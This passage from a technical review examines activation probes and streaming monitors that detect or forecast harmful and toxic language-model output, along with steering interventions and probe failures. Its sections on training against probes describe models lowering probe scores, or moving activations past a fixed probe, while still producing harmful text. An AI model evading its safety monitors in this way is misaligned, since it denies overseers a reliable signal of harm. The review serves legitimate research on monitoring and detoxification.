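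The penalty has a smaller effect in fine-tuning, at three responses in 100. In an appendix, Wehner and Fritz tried three ways of combining ten probes, each at four penalty strengths. The share of toxic responses ranged from 32 to 42 percent, compared with 40 percent without a penalty, and two of the twelve settings produced more toxic responses than no penalty. Stronger penalties didn't consistently help, and these results give little evidence that the penalty works.

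Fine-tuning revealed a weakness in using AUROC to judge whether a probe survives training. The penalty lowered the AUROC of the probes used in training only a little, from 0.974 to 0.942 with one probe and to 0.958 with ten. Wehner and Fritz believe that the model learned to lower the probe scores of all responses while mostly keeping the order of toxic and non-toxic ones, and AUROC depends only on that order. A monitor that kept its old threshold would miss more toxic responses, and its operators would have to choose a new threshold using fresh labelled data.

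The ten probes also differed considerably from one another. Wehner and Fritz trained each one on a different set of 500 comments, and the average cosine similarity between their weight vectors was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Evidently, many different directions in the activations can separate toxic responses from non-toxic ones, so there is no particular reason to think that the model uses the direction a given probe finds.

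## Forecasting toxic or harmful text before it appears

A score is a forecast only if it comes from a prefix that is still harmless and the label depends on text the model writes afterwards. Few experiments meet both conditions, and those that come close measure harmful content in general, not toxicity alone. Einbinder and colleagues come closest to measuring toxicity. Their judge model labels any slur, strong profanity or specific insult as unsafe, but it also labels instructions for committing a crime as unsafe.

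*ForeSight* makes its prediction from h₁, the earliest point during a response at which a forecast is possible. A single token is almost never harmful, so a correct prediction from h₁ forecasts later text rather than detecting harm already present, though it may depend mostly on the prompt. With longer prefixes, the response itself can contribute more to the prediction.

### Eight continuations of a safe prefix

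The *SingProbe Technical Report* contains the most direct test. SingProbe reads the hidden states of the model that writes the response, here Ling-3.0-flash. Its developers collected 500 queries, each with the safe opening of a response. They describe 350 of the pairs as unsafe in origin and 150 as safe, presumably based on how the original response continued. For each pair, they recorded SingProbe's score at the last token of the opening and had Ling write eight continuations of it. A separate guard model, YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B, then labelled each completed response as safe or unsafe.

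About 12 percent of the 4,000 continuations were unsafe. The rate rose with the opening's score, from about 2 percent for the lowest-scoring openings through 8, 14, 16 and 20 percent to about 43 percent for the highest-scoring.

Even at the highest scores, more than half of the continuations were safe. Those scores are not necessarily wrong, because the same safe opening can lead to either a safe or an unsafe continuation. Even if the 350 openings taken from unsafe responses produced every unsafe continuation in the experiment, only about 17 percent of their continuations would be unsafe. Labeling those openings by their original responses would have put the risk at 100 percent for each one.

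The "safe" openings probably come from the developers' own benchmark, in which another model, Kimi-K2.6, labeled them safe. If YuFeng classifies an opening as unsafe, it may label all eight completed responses unsafe for that reason, whatever Ling adds. A high score would then reflect detection of harmful text already present rather than forecasting. Running YuFeng on the openings alone would show how often it classifies them as unsafe.

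### Across queries or within one

The published results pool all 500 pairs and do not compare different openings for the same query. A probe that only recognised the query could therefore produce the same rising pattern, for example if Ling continued harmfully 40 percent of the time for one query and 2 percent for another, whatever the opening. This explanation is plausible because SingProbe can recover a query's intent from response positions, as the previous section described.

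The origin of the openings can't explain the whole pattern. If the probe had only separated the 350 openings from the 150, no group could have had an unsafe rate much above 17 percent, but the top group reached 43. So the score must also distinguish among the 350, either by query or by something in the opening. The experiment also lacks a text-only baseline, such as a guard that scores the same openings from their words alone, which would have shown whether the hidden states add anything.

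A follow-up experiment on guiding generation comes closer to a within-query test. The developers chose 16 openings for which three to five of the eight continuations had been unsafe. Ling generated 24 different 64-token branches from each opening, 384 in total. The developers recorded SingProbe's score at the end of each branch, sampled eight continuations from there (3,072 in total), and simulated dropping the highest-scoring branches.

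Dropping branches at random left the unsafe rate at about 76 percent. Dropping the half with the highest SingProbe scores reduced it to 53 percent, the same as dropping the half with the highest observed unsafe rates. Dropping the top 90 percent reduced it to 22 percent when branches were ranked by SingProbe score, and close to zero when they were ranked by observed unsafe rate.

If all the branches average 76 percent and the retained half averages 53, the dropped half must average about 99, so in nearly every dropped branch all eight continuations were unsafe. The most likely reason is that many of these branches already contained unsafe text, which no continuation could remove. The openings were safe, but the next 64 tokens did not have to be. Much of SingProbe's success here may therefore come from detecting unsafe text already in the branch rather than forecasting it.

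It's also unclear whether the developers ranked the branches separately for each opening or all 384 together. If they ranked them together, the 38 branches left at the end could come mostly from a few low-risk openings. The branches also don't represent what Ling would normally write. Average risk should stay constant as a response grows, but it rose from roughly half in the initial sample to 76 percent. This may be because the 24 stretches had to differ, which would remove refusals as duplicates if they tend to repeat the same wording.

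### Finding the onset

Measuring how early a monitor reacts requires a label for where the harm begins. FineHarm, a dataset that accompanies *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), has a label for every token. A language model labels whole sentences, and the content words in each harmful sentence count as harmful. SingProbe's developers inspected these labels by hand and found a lot of noise. They also point out that most unsafe responses in existing datasets turn harmful near the start, so a monitor can seem to detect harm early just by reacting to the query.

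*From Judgment to Interference* uses a separate model to monitor the response as it is generated. This monitor caught about half of the harmful responses within the first 10 percent of their tokens and over 80 percent within the first 30 percent. These positions are measured from the start of the response, not from where the harmful text begins. If the first sentence of a 200-token response is harmful, an alarm at token 20 may come too late to be a forecast.

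Most of the studies compare their monitors with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a family of separate guard models that read a response token by token. To label its training data, the developers sampled several continuations of each prefix, estimated the risk from the share that were unsafe, and had a language model verify the result. Prefixes before a boundary are labelled safe, and those from the boundary onward are labelled unsafe or "controversial", which a strict setting treats as unsafe and a loose one as safe. The guard therefore learns to recognise when a response has become unsafe, even though its labels were made by sampling continuations. Kavumba and colleagues use the words "To build a bomb, first you must" to show how this differs from forecasting. A boundary detector may still call these words safe, but a forecaster should give them a high score.

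SingProbe's developers built a benchmark, SingStreamBench, to catch monitors that get the timing right for the wrong reasons. They took queries and responses from existing safety datasets and kept those whose labels three judge models unanimously confirmed. Kimi-K2.6 then assessed each response one sentence at a time, together with everything before it, until the text became unsafe. The onset is the start of the sentence that made it unsafe. The examples fall into six tiers.

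| Tier | Query | Response | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original | Original | None in particular; it gives ordinary performance |
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe refusal | Flagging a response because of the query |
| 2 | Original | Safe opening, then a safe continuation | Treating an opening as unsafe because harm often follows it |
| 3 | Original | Background or a disclaimer, then the unsafe response | Missing or delaying an alarm because of a safe introduction |
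| 4 | Background text, then the original | Original unsafe response | Losing track of the response's risk in a long query |
| 5 | One unsafe question among safe ones | Safe text, then unsafe text | Relying on the query or on a fixed position |

The core version has 210 manually verified examples and the larger one has 2,428. On the core version, SingProbe's token AUROC was 0.960, compared with 0.890 for the best Qwen3Guard-Stream model. On FineHarm, SingProbe and the best Qwen3Guard-Stream model both scored 0.955. SingProbe's advantage thus appears on examples with longer safe passages, but its developers designed those examples, and its training data includes refusals of unsafe queries like those in tier 1. The published scores combine all six tiers, so they don't show which mistakes each monitor made.

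Tier 2 also puts forecasters at a disadvantage. Its openings come from examples that begin safely, many of which later turned unsafe in full. A well-calibrated forecaster might give such an opening a 40 percent chance of turning unsafe, but the benchmark rewards the lowest possible score. SingStreamBench is therefore a good test of whether a monitor avoids flagging text before harm appears, but a poor test of whether it can predict harm.

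### Harm within the next 16 tokens

*AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor trained to predict harm a short distance ahead in the text. It reads activations from the generating model (Qwen3-8B or Gemma 4 E4B), eight layers from the top. It targets implicit harm, such as a kindly worded reply that encourages self-harm or gives dangerous medical advice. Such text can score close to zero for toxicity, so these results are weak evidence about predicting rude text.

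AERIC adds up three linear scores. The hazard score learns from a label that depends on o, the position of the first harmful token:

zₜ = 1 if 0 ≤ o − t ≤ H, and 0 otherwise

AERIC's state at step t depends only on the tokens before t, so it corresponds to hₜ₋₁ in the convention used so far. In the library reply, the onset is the sixth token. With H = 2, the label would be positive at h₃, h₄ and h₅, all before the insult, and would return to 0 at h₆. AERIC uses H = 16 and takes its onsets from FineHarm. Unlike the prefix value, the label doesn't count harm further ahead, so a response certain to turn harmful in 40 tokens has a prefix value of 1 but a hazard label of 0.

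The support score is evidence against an alarm and is meant to prevent alarms over replies that deal with distressing subjects appropriately. Its positive examples are safe, supportive or calming responses, and its negative examples come from shortly before or after harm begins.

The residual score compares safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, using 981 matched prompts. If p is a summary of the prompt's activations, the score for a state h is r = w · (h − p) + b. Training penalises the model unless the unsafe answer scores at least 1 higher than the safe one:

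L = max(0, 1 − r_unsafe + r_safe)

Both answers have the same prompt summary p, so it cancels in the difference between their scores, leaving w · (h_unsafe − h_safe). The summary therefore does not affect the learned w. Training is within-prompt because w can reduce the loss only by separating the two answers. When the monitor runs, subtracting p shifts all the scores for a prompt by the same amount, which changes how responses to different prompts compare.

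The total is gₜ = fₜ − αcₜ + βrₜ, where f, c and r are the hazard, support and residual scores. AERIC smooths it with a moving average, mₜ = 0.3gₜ + 0.7mₜ₋₁. Together, the three scores have only 387 trainable parameters, because a fixed projection first reduces each state to 128 dimensions.

The main tests use DiaSafety, with 1,094 dialogue responses whose safety often depends on context, and Harmful Advice, with 550 examples. The table gives AUROCs for AERIC on Qwen3-8B.

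| Monitor | DiaSafety | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard score only | 0.684 | 0.687 |
| Hazard and support | 0.699 | 0.843 |
| All three scores | 0.714 | 0.858 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 0.683 | 0.822 |

On Gemma, the full monitor reached 0.718 and 0.829. The 95 percent confidence intervals for AERIC and Qwen3Guard-Stream overlap on both datasets. Because both monitors scored the same examples, this overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, and comparing them on each resampled dataset would be more informative. Qwen3Guard-Stream had a slightly higher area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of ranking, than AERIC on Qwen3-8B for DiaSafety, at 0.641 against 0.634.

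These AUROCs don't measure forecasting, because they use the smoothed score at the end of the completed response. With a smoothing factor of 0.3, the last ten tokens carry 97 percent of the weight, and any harm is usually already in the text by then. The hazard score is also poorly suited to this test because its label returns to 0 after the onset of harm. This may be why it does no better than Qwen3Guard-Stream on DiaSafety and much worse on Harmful Advice. Testing the forecast would require scoring harmful responses before the onset of harm and comparing them with safe responses at the same positions.

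Timing results of this kind exist for a medical version of SingProbe, though they concern factual errors such as a wrong dose. One of its four signals predicts whether an identifiable error will appear within the next 32 tokens, and another marks the point at which an error becomes identifiable. In harmful responses, 55 percent of first alarms came at or before that point. This figure doesn't isolate the predictive signal's contribution, because it includes alarms exactly at that point and the alarm rule combines all four signals.

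### Learning the prefix value

Other monitors try to estimate the prefix value itself, the expected harm of the finished response given the text so far. Kavumba and colleagues built StreamGuard, a separate guard that does this, from Llama 3 models with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters. It reads only the text, not the activations of the model writing it, so its results show how well harm can be predicted from text alone.

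Each training target is the average of a Qwen3Guard model's scores for 16 rollouts, four from each of two Llama 3 and two Qwen2.5 models. At the end of the response, the target is the actual label. Sampling rollouts throughout the opening and then only at intervals gave nearly the same results as sampling them at every token.

The main timing test uses 813 unsafe responses in which the unsafe sentence is annotated. The 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard flagged 92.6 percent of them on time and 2.5 percent late, and missed 4.9 percent. The strict Qwen3Guard-Stream model of the same size flagged 89.9 percent on time and 2.2 percent late, and missed 7.9 percent. On safe responses that resemble unsafe ones, the false alarm rates were similar, at 4.5 percent for StreamGuard and 4.6 percent for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

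An alarm counts as "on time" here if it comes by the end of the unsafe sentence, even if it follows the harmful words. In 91 percent of the responses, the unsafe sentence is the first, which leaves little or no safe text to forecast from. On this test, training on future risk made StreamGuard miss fewer responses, which accounts for its entire advantage, but didn't make its alarms earlier. Among the responses that each guard caught, about 97 percent of StreamGuard's alarms were on time, compared with about 98 percent of Qwen3Guard-Stream's.

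The choice of rollouts matters more than the choice of positions. When Kavumba and colleagues used rollouts from Llama 3 8B alone, 93.8 percent of the alarms were on time, compared with 85.9 percent for Qwen2.5 7B alone. A guard trained on other models' continuations can therefore over- or underestimate the risk for the model it monitors. Taking the highest of the 16 scores instead of the average raised the share of on-time alarms to 95.1 percent, but also raised false alarms on the safe responses to 6.8 percent.

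Einbinder and colleagues avoid this problem by using the monitored model's own responses and hidden states. They sampled 16 or 24 responses to each of 5,000 prompts and trained a three-layer network to predict a response's final label from the hidden state at each token. They gave each token the label of its response and ran no extra rollouts from the prefix. They then averaged the predictions over each quarter of the response and measured the AUROC.

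| Dataset | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.952 | 0.957 | 0.953 | 0.962 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.958 |
| BeaverTails | 0.957 | 0.964 | 0.944 | 0.938 |

The scores are high from the start and barely change, although the best possible accuracy rises as the response grows. Either the prompt and the first few words determine most outcomes, or the network fails to use what comes later. Some responses may also have turned harmful within the first quarter, since Einbinder and colleagues didn't exclude such responses. Each AUROC pools responses to different prompts. Their data has many responses per prompt, so they could have shown how much of the 0.95 came from the prompt by comparing responses within each prompt and reporting a score at h₀.

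As estimates of probability, the predictions are less impressive. The expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, lies between 0.13 and 0.20. That is about as large as the overall rate of unsafe responses, which was roughly 14 percent for HH-RLHF and BeaverTails and 21 percent for PKU-SafeRLHF. The training loss may be partly to blame, because it gives unsafe examples a weight of 0.7 and safe ones 0.3. With ordinary cross-entropy and these weights, a prefix with a true risk of 14 percent would get a prediction of

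0.7 × 0.14 / (0.7 × 0.14 + 0.3 × 0.86) = 0.28

or twice the true risk. The actual loss also gives less weight to easy examples, which distorts the probabilities further. The ranking of responses can survive all this, but the predictions aren't prefix values in the strict sense.

### Choosing the next token by its forecast

Einbinder and colleagues also used their estimator to choose tokens, which gives better evidence that it tracks the response. The software draws a candidate for the next token, runs the model on it and checks whether the predicted chance of a safe response is above a threshold. If not, it draws up to 39 more candidates and takes the first that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest predicted chance.

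The share of safe responses rose from 84 to 93.5 percent on HH-RLHF, from 76 to 93.5 percent on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 86 to 92.5 percent on BeaverTails. The estimator must have distinguished between possible next tokens to produce these gains, because all the candidates at a given step follow the same prompt and prefix. If its estimate depended only on the prompt, it would accept or reject all of them together, and the responses would be no safer.

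In one example, a user asks for tips for an aspiring jewel thief. The model begins with a disclaimer, then says that it can certainly provide "some". Without the filter, the next word is "advice", and the model goes on to discuss planning a heist. The filter changes that word to "tips", and the response is then about appraising and collecting jewellery. The filter can also make a response worse. When asked about Molotov cocktails, the model declines without the filter but begins to describe how they are made when the filter is on.

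Einbinder and colleagues used the same judge model to label the training data and to evaluate the results, so the filter may exploit that judge's quirks. The judge agreed with their own ratings on 91 percent of 280 examples. The settings that produced the gains also allowed the filter to interfere with 45, 85 and 65 percent of safe responses on the three datasets, respectively. The experiment has no text-only version, so it doesn't show that hidden states predict the next step better than a classifier given the same text would.

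To set the threshold, the researchers took about 1,000 held-out prompts, kept the safe responses and recorded the lowest prediction each one reached. If the filter may disturb at most 5 percent of safe responses, the threshold goes just above the lowest 5 percent of these predictions, with a small correction for sample size. This limit holds on average even if the estimator is badly calibrated, as long as future safe responses resemble the held-out ones. In tests, the share of safe responses disturbed stayed close to the chosen limit.

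### Early alarms and false alarms

*AERIC* tests how soon its monitor raises an alarm when a model responds to harmful requests from HarmBench and SocialHarmBench. The researchers instructed the model to answer directly without refusing. They had set the monitor's threshold on FineHarm data so that it flagged at most 10 percent of safe responses there.

| Model and requests | AERIC, by token 8 | AERIC, by token 64 | Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, by token 64 |
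|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HarmBench | 57.5% | 64.4% | 10.6% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 34.4% | 46.6% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, SocialHarmBench | 63.5% | 68.5% | 7.2% |
| Gemma, SocialHarmBench | 67.6% | 73.6% | 29.6% |

If each alarm stopped the response, users would avoid seeing between 24 and 42 tokens on average. But the comparison with Qwen3Guard-Stream is unfair, because that guard and the other baselines ran at their standard settings, which may produce far fewer false alarms than the 10 percent allowed for AERIC. A threshold that allowed them as many false alarms as AERIC would also have increased their early alarms. On the FineHarm calibration data, halving the false-alarm budget to 5 percent reduced the share of harmful responses that AERIC caught within 16 tokens from 90 to 77 percent for Qwen3-8B.

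The test also counts every alarm as a success without checking whether the response was harmful. Since all the requests are harmful, a monitor that only recognised harmful requests would score well even when the model answered safely. Most of AERIC's alarms came within the first eight tokens, when there was little response to judge, and part of its score depends directly on the prompt summary. The test includes no ordinary requests, so it doesn't measure how often AERIC would interrupt them.

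SingProbe's developers measured false alarms on ordinary requests by having Ling-3.0-flash answer questions from five datasets of mathematics, programming, science and general instructions. Averaged over the datasets, the response score raised a false alarm on 0.01 percent of the answers, compared with 0.05 to 0.07 percent for the Qwen3Guard-Stream models. With the smaller Ling-3.0-tiny, the rate was 0.04 percent. Nearly all the alarms came from the general instructions. Mathematics and programming questions offer few chances for a false alarm, so these rates probably understate what would happen in conversations about medicine, crime or sex.

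SingProbe's results on freely generated answers to more provocative requests depended on the base model. The developers compared it with three other detectors, scoring each of the four against the majority verdict of the other three. Averaged over three datasets, SingProbe had the highest F1 score with Ling-3.0-flash, at 0.645 against 0.596 for the next best, but the lowest with Ling-3.0-tiny, at 0.473. These scores measure agreement between detectors, and because unsafe answers were rare, a few disagreements can change them considerably.

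### The cost of a score at every token

Monitors that reuse the generating model's states need much less compute than separate guards. With 8,192-token prompts and 1,024-token answers, SingProbe increased the time between tokens by 0.18 to 0.45 percent, depending on how many requests the system handled at once. Applying it to the prompt as well increased the time to the first token by about 1 to 2 percent.

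AERIC increased the total time for 64-token answers by 2.3 percent, compared with 79 percent for Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B. WildGuard, a guard for complete responses that was rerun after every eight tokens, more than tripled the time. In these tests, the guard and the generator ran alternately on one graphics card. A service that runs them in parallel can avoid much of the delay, but it still has to do the extra computation. The text guards that Kavumba and colleagues tested took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. That is 24 to 97 percent of the time an 8-billion-parameter Llama model needs to produce a token, but only 2 to 10 percent of the time a 70-billion-parameter one needs.

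## Experiments that change the activations

The forecasting experiments do not show whether the activations that predict toxic text also help to produce it. Testing this requires changing the activations while the model generates text.

A probe can predict insults from a number in the activations that no later computation uses. Changing that number won't affect the response. A number can also make insults more likely without helping to predict them. Suppose it raises the scores of insulting words but has the same value in every response. A probe on it has an AUROC of 0.5 because it never varies. But lowering it until an insult's score drops by 2 divides the odds of that word by e², or about 7.4, which cuts its probability from 20 percent to about 3 percent.

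Real models show milder versions of this. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the best directions for detecting truthfulness or sentiment with the best directions for changing them. The two differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe could detect whether an answer would be correct, but in small tests, pushing along directions chosen in seven different ways did not consistently change correctness.

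*CausalDetox* (2026) changes the activations of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions. It selects the heads by their estimated causal effect on toxicity. This lowered human-rated toxicity by 23.3 percent, compared with 15.4 percent for a method that selects heads by probe accuracy. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the gap may not be due only to how they select heads.

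When a concept can be read from a model's activations, pushing the activations along the concept's direction often changes the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how well a concept could be read from a state using the model's own output layer, and how far pushing along its direction changed the output. Across 24 families of concepts, the correlation between the two measures was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Pushing did not change the output for concepts that were present in the activations but not aligned with the output words.

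### Suppressing directions found in toxic responses

In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for toxic tokens in the model's own text. They took 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with toxicity scores above 0.5, had the model continue each one for up to 20 tokens and scored the continuations with a classifier. They then masked or removed one token at a time and scored the text again. A token counted as toxic if the score fell by at least 0.5 without it. In the library reply, "idiot" would probably count as toxic, unlike "six".

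For each toxic token, they collected the final-layer state that had selected it, which is h₅ in the library reply. They then computed the direction in which a small change to that state would raise the token's probability fastest. With a linear output layer, this gradient is

g = u_y − Σ pₖ uₖ

where uₖ is the vector that the output layer uses to score word k, pₖ is that word's probability and y is the toxic token. A singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that a set of vectors has most in common, reduced the gradients to a subspace of 1,024 directions. At every step of generation, the method removes part of the state that lies in this subspace:

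h′ = h − βPh

Here P projects the state onto the subspace, and β sets the strength of the change.

Singh and colleagues tested the method on the hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts and measured toxicity by the average Detoxify score of 20 new tokens. They measured fluency by perplexity on Wikipedia text. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

| Model | β | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
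|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.5 | 50.4% | 31.4% | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | 0.6 | 39.3% | 25.9% | 9.0 | 12.2 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.3 | 50.9% | 36.2% | 13.4 | 15.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.1 | 54.3% | 53.9% | 30.0 | 30.2 |

Toxicity fell by about a third in the first three models, while perplexity rose by 15 to 36 percent. Average accuracy on seven benchmark tasks barely changed. Singh and colleagues attribute the failure on GPT-2 Medium to the model's small capacity, but a simpler explanation is that its states have only 1,024 numbers, so 1,024 independent directions fill the entire space. The method then shrinks every state by 10 percent, which leaves the ranking of the next words unchanged.

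In the larger models, the experiment shows that these directions influence toxicity, but this almost follows from how the directions are defined. The vector g is the toxic word's own output vector minus an average over all words, so the method weakens the part of the state that the output layer uses to score such words. In one example, the prompt ends "I'm starting to think she's full", and the original model continues with "of" and a swear word, while the altered model continues with "of it". The accusation is much the same, but the toxicity score drops from 0.93 to 0.0006.

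The subspace is also large, covering 1,024 of the 4,096 dimensions in Mistral-7B. Singh and colleagues do not compare it with the same number of random directions, so some of the effect could come from disturbing the model in general. They found that changing early and middle layers did little and that changing the final layer reduced toxicity the most. The directions were built from output vectors, so one would expect this result however much the earlier layers contribute to toxicity.

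Another variant uses a probe on the final-layer state to predict whether the next token will be toxic, and removes the subspace only if so. On Mistral-7B, this lowered toxicity to 28.6 percent with a perplexity of 8.6, better on both measures than removing the subspace at every step. The probe's timing may explain the improvement, but so may the larger β used in this variant. *GAPS* (2026) likewise found that steering only at selected tokens worked better than steering at all of them on RealToxicityPrompts. Both results suggest that predicting toxicity can be useful even if the prediction is only one token ahead.

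### Directions from text the model did not generate

In *DAPI*, Cho, Kim and Ko (2025) trained their probes on Wikipedia discussion comments that people had written and labelled. They fed the comments through GPT-2 Large, averaged the last-layer states and fitted a separate vector for each of five categories: insult, identity hate, obscenity, threat and other toxic text. They used separate vectors because they expected a single toxicity vector to represent rare categories poorly, and only 478 of the 159,571 comments were threats.

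During generation, the method averages last-layer states over all the text so far and finds the most similar category vector. It subtracts that vector, multiplied by about 17, from the state that selects the next token. If no vector has a positive similarity, it changes nothing. The average Perspective score on the hardest RealToxicityPrompts fell from 0.415 to 0.089, or to 0.224 with a single vector. On prompts where threat was the highest-scoring category, a single vector reduced toxicity from 0.534 to 0.313, while separate vectors reduced it to 0.148 even with a fixed multiplier.

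Perplexity on Wikipedia text barely changed, from 18.77 to 18.78. This is weak evidence about the fluency of detoxified text, because the method presumably stays inactive on most encyclopedia articles. When Cho and colleagues forced it to act despite negative similarities, perplexity rose to 21.9. In their human evaluation, which is more informative, four raters compared continuations of 100 prompts and found the method's text about as natural as GPT-2's.

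These results are weak evidence about how the model comes to write toxic text, because subtracting a vector v from the last state has a simple effect on the word scores:

W(h − αv) = Wh − αWv

W is the output matrix and α is the multiplier. If we ignore any normalisation before W is applied, the last term does not depend on h, so subtracting v lowers the scores of the same words by the same amounts, whatever the model was about to write.

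Cho and colleagues examined which words lie closest to each vector. For threats, they include "kill" and "stabbing". For identity hate, they include "homosexuals", "lesbians" and "LGBT". These words are not hateful themselves, but they name groups that hateful comments often attack. Subtracting the identity-hate vector therefore also makes the model less likely to mention gay people in harmless sentences. The intervention lowers toxicity scores even though the probe has partly learned a topic that accompanies toxicity.

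Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, derived their changes from toxic and neutral prompts. They compared the average activations for the two kinds of prompt, picked the layers that differed most and scaled down those layers' output during generation. A second method edits the weights permanently:

W_new = W − α δμᵀ / ‖μ‖²

In this formula, W is a weight matrix inside a layer, μ is the average activation for toxic text and δ is the difference between the toxic and neutral averages. The edit leaves only activations perpendicular to μ unaffected. Beniwal and Singh say that it leaves neutral text alone, but the neutral examples were paraphrases of the toxic ones, so their activations probably overlap considerably with μ.

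The experiments covered five models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Two guard models judged whether each response was unsafe, a wider category than toxicity. According to one of them, PolyGuard, the weight edit reduced TinyLlama's unsafe responses from 44.6 to 29.8 percent, while perplexity rose from 17.6 to 19.5. On Llama 3.2, an edit of moderate strength reduced the rate from 37.8 to 32.2 percent. Part of that drop may be noise, because the unedited Llama model scored 37.8 percent in one run and 39.8 in another.

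Editing ten layers at the highest strength reduced Llama's unsafe rate to zero, but this result was misleading because the output was incoherent and perplexity had risen from 22 to 9,297. Edits to the attention layers made responses safer according to Llama Guard but less safe according to PolyGuard.

Beniwal and Singh identified different layers in different models. Toxic prompts made the most difference in the early layers of Qwen 2.5, while in Llama 3.2 they identified late layers using a gradient-based score. These layers respond most to toxic input, but they may not be the ones that make the output toxic.

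| Study | Text behind the directions | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | The model's own toxic responses | Final-layer states |
| Cho and colleagues | Human-written comments | Final-layer states |
| Beniwal and Singh | Toxic and neutral prompts | Layer outputs or weights |

### Skipping whole layers

Waldis and colleagues tested their finding that less toxic models hold more information about the prompt's toxicity. They had the pre-trained OLMo model continue prompts while skipping one of layers 2 to 10 at a time, the layers where probes detected toxicity especially well. Skipping a layer raised expected maximum toxicity by 2.0 on average, and skipping layer 7 raised it by 6.2. These figures are presumably in hundredths of the usual score. Profanity rose by up to 16.0, while threats hardly increased.

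They conclude that the link is causal. If so, the same information both predicts toxicity and helps prevent it, just as fire engines are a sign of fire damage and also limit it. Pushing activations away from a "toxic prompt" direction could then make the replies more toxic.

But skipping a layer does not isolate this information. Each layer adds its result to the state it receives:

hˡ⁺¹ = hˡ + F(hˡ)

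Skipping the layer deletes F(hˡ), which includes whatever the layer computes about grammar, topic and word choice. It keeps hˡ, which includes whatever earlier layers recorded about the prompt's toxicity. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the information about toxicity. Li and Harris also found that skipping a layer could turn a refusal into a harmful answer, even though skipping doesn't target any particular information.

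Another problem is that the measure uses the highest toxicity score among 25 responses. If the scores for a prompt are roughly normally distributed, the highest of 25 lies about two standard deviations above the mean. An increase in the standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.18 would therefore raise the highest score by about 0.06, nearly the whole effect at layer 7, without making the average response more toxic. Skipping a layer could easily cause such an increase by damaging the model and making its writing more erratic. Skipping layers that hold little information about toxicity would have provided a comparison, but Waldis and colleagues limited the test to nine layers of one model because of the computation required.

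### Training a model against a probe

Training can also change the activations, as Wehner and Fritz showed for toxicity. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) does the same for harmfulness and honesty, and examines the effect on the probe more closely. Its harmfulness experiments used a Llama 3 model whose refusals the researchers had removed and a Mistral model that had never learned to refuse.

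At each training step, the model responded to eight harmful and eight benign prompts, and a probe scored every response token at layer 19. The probe's part of the loss for one token is

L = max(0, 1 + z)

where z is the probe's score, positive for harmful text. The loss reaches zero once the score is −1 or lower. A second term kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones.

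When the researchers kept the probe fixed, its loss went to zero, but the harmfulness of the answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and benign text had both shifted to the safe side of the probe's boundary but were still separate from each other. Wehner and Fritz suspected a similar shift in their fine-tuning experiment. The activations' position along the probe's direction evidently did not determine whether the model answered harmfully. However, training changed every layer, so later layers could have adapted to the shift.

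Refitting the probe after every step made the answers much less harmful. The probe's direction turned by up to 90 degrees during training, so no single direction represented harmfulness throughout. In a separate experiment on honesty, a linear probe trained this way raised the model's score from 0.47 to 0.63.

The less harmful models rarely refused outright. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many other responses, especially from Mistral, were garbled. The probe penalised harmful activations but provided no signal for what a good answer would look like.

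After training, new linear probes could still detect harmfulness, with AUROCs of 0.87 on Mistral (0.88 before training) and 0.90 on Llama (0.89 before). For this test, the researchers fed labelled responses from an existing dataset through the trained models. The result shows that the trained models' activations still carry information about harm in text from elsewhere. It doesn't establish that a probe would detect the harmful responses these models now write, or predict them in advance.

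### What an intervention adds to a forecast

A successful intervention makes it less likely that a probe's accuracy comes from information the model ignores. If the model uses a direction to produce toxic text, a probe on that direction is more likely to work on new kinds of prompts than one that depends on a coincidence in its training data. This evidence is limited, however, because intervening on a direction can lower toxicity scores even when the direction tracks something other than toxicity, as with the identity-hate vector.

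The size of the effect doesn't show how accurately the activations would predict toxicity. Subtracting a fixed vector from the last state penalises rude words equally in responses that were about to turn toxic and in those that were not, so it would work even if no probe could tell them apart. False alarms, calibration and any advantage over a classifier that reads the text need separate measurements. None of these toxicity studies measured how well its directions predict toxicity from a clean prefix.

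The interventions also don't show how early the causes of toxicity appear. The methods of Singh and colleagues and of Cho and colleagues can act at every step, including the one that selects the toxic word, and that step alone could account for their success. To show an earlier cause, an experiment would have to change a state such as h₂ in the library reply, make no changes at later steps, and find that "idiot" becomes less likely three tokens later.

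## Controls, failed results and the design of a convincing test

Most of the probes described so far did well on test data that resembled their training data. They may have detected harm or toxicity, or only wording that accompanies it in one dataset. Researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities by changing the test data, the source of the text and the classifier they compare with the probe.

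### Probes that learn phrasing

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last-layer state at the final prompt token in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They took malicious requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. The probes correctly classified more than 98 percent of held-out examples from the same collections. On two new collections of malicious requests, no probe detected more than 43 percent, and one for Llama 3.1 70B detected 0.4 percent of one collection. That probe correctly classified about 95 percent of unfamiliar harmless instructions because it classified almost everything as harmless.

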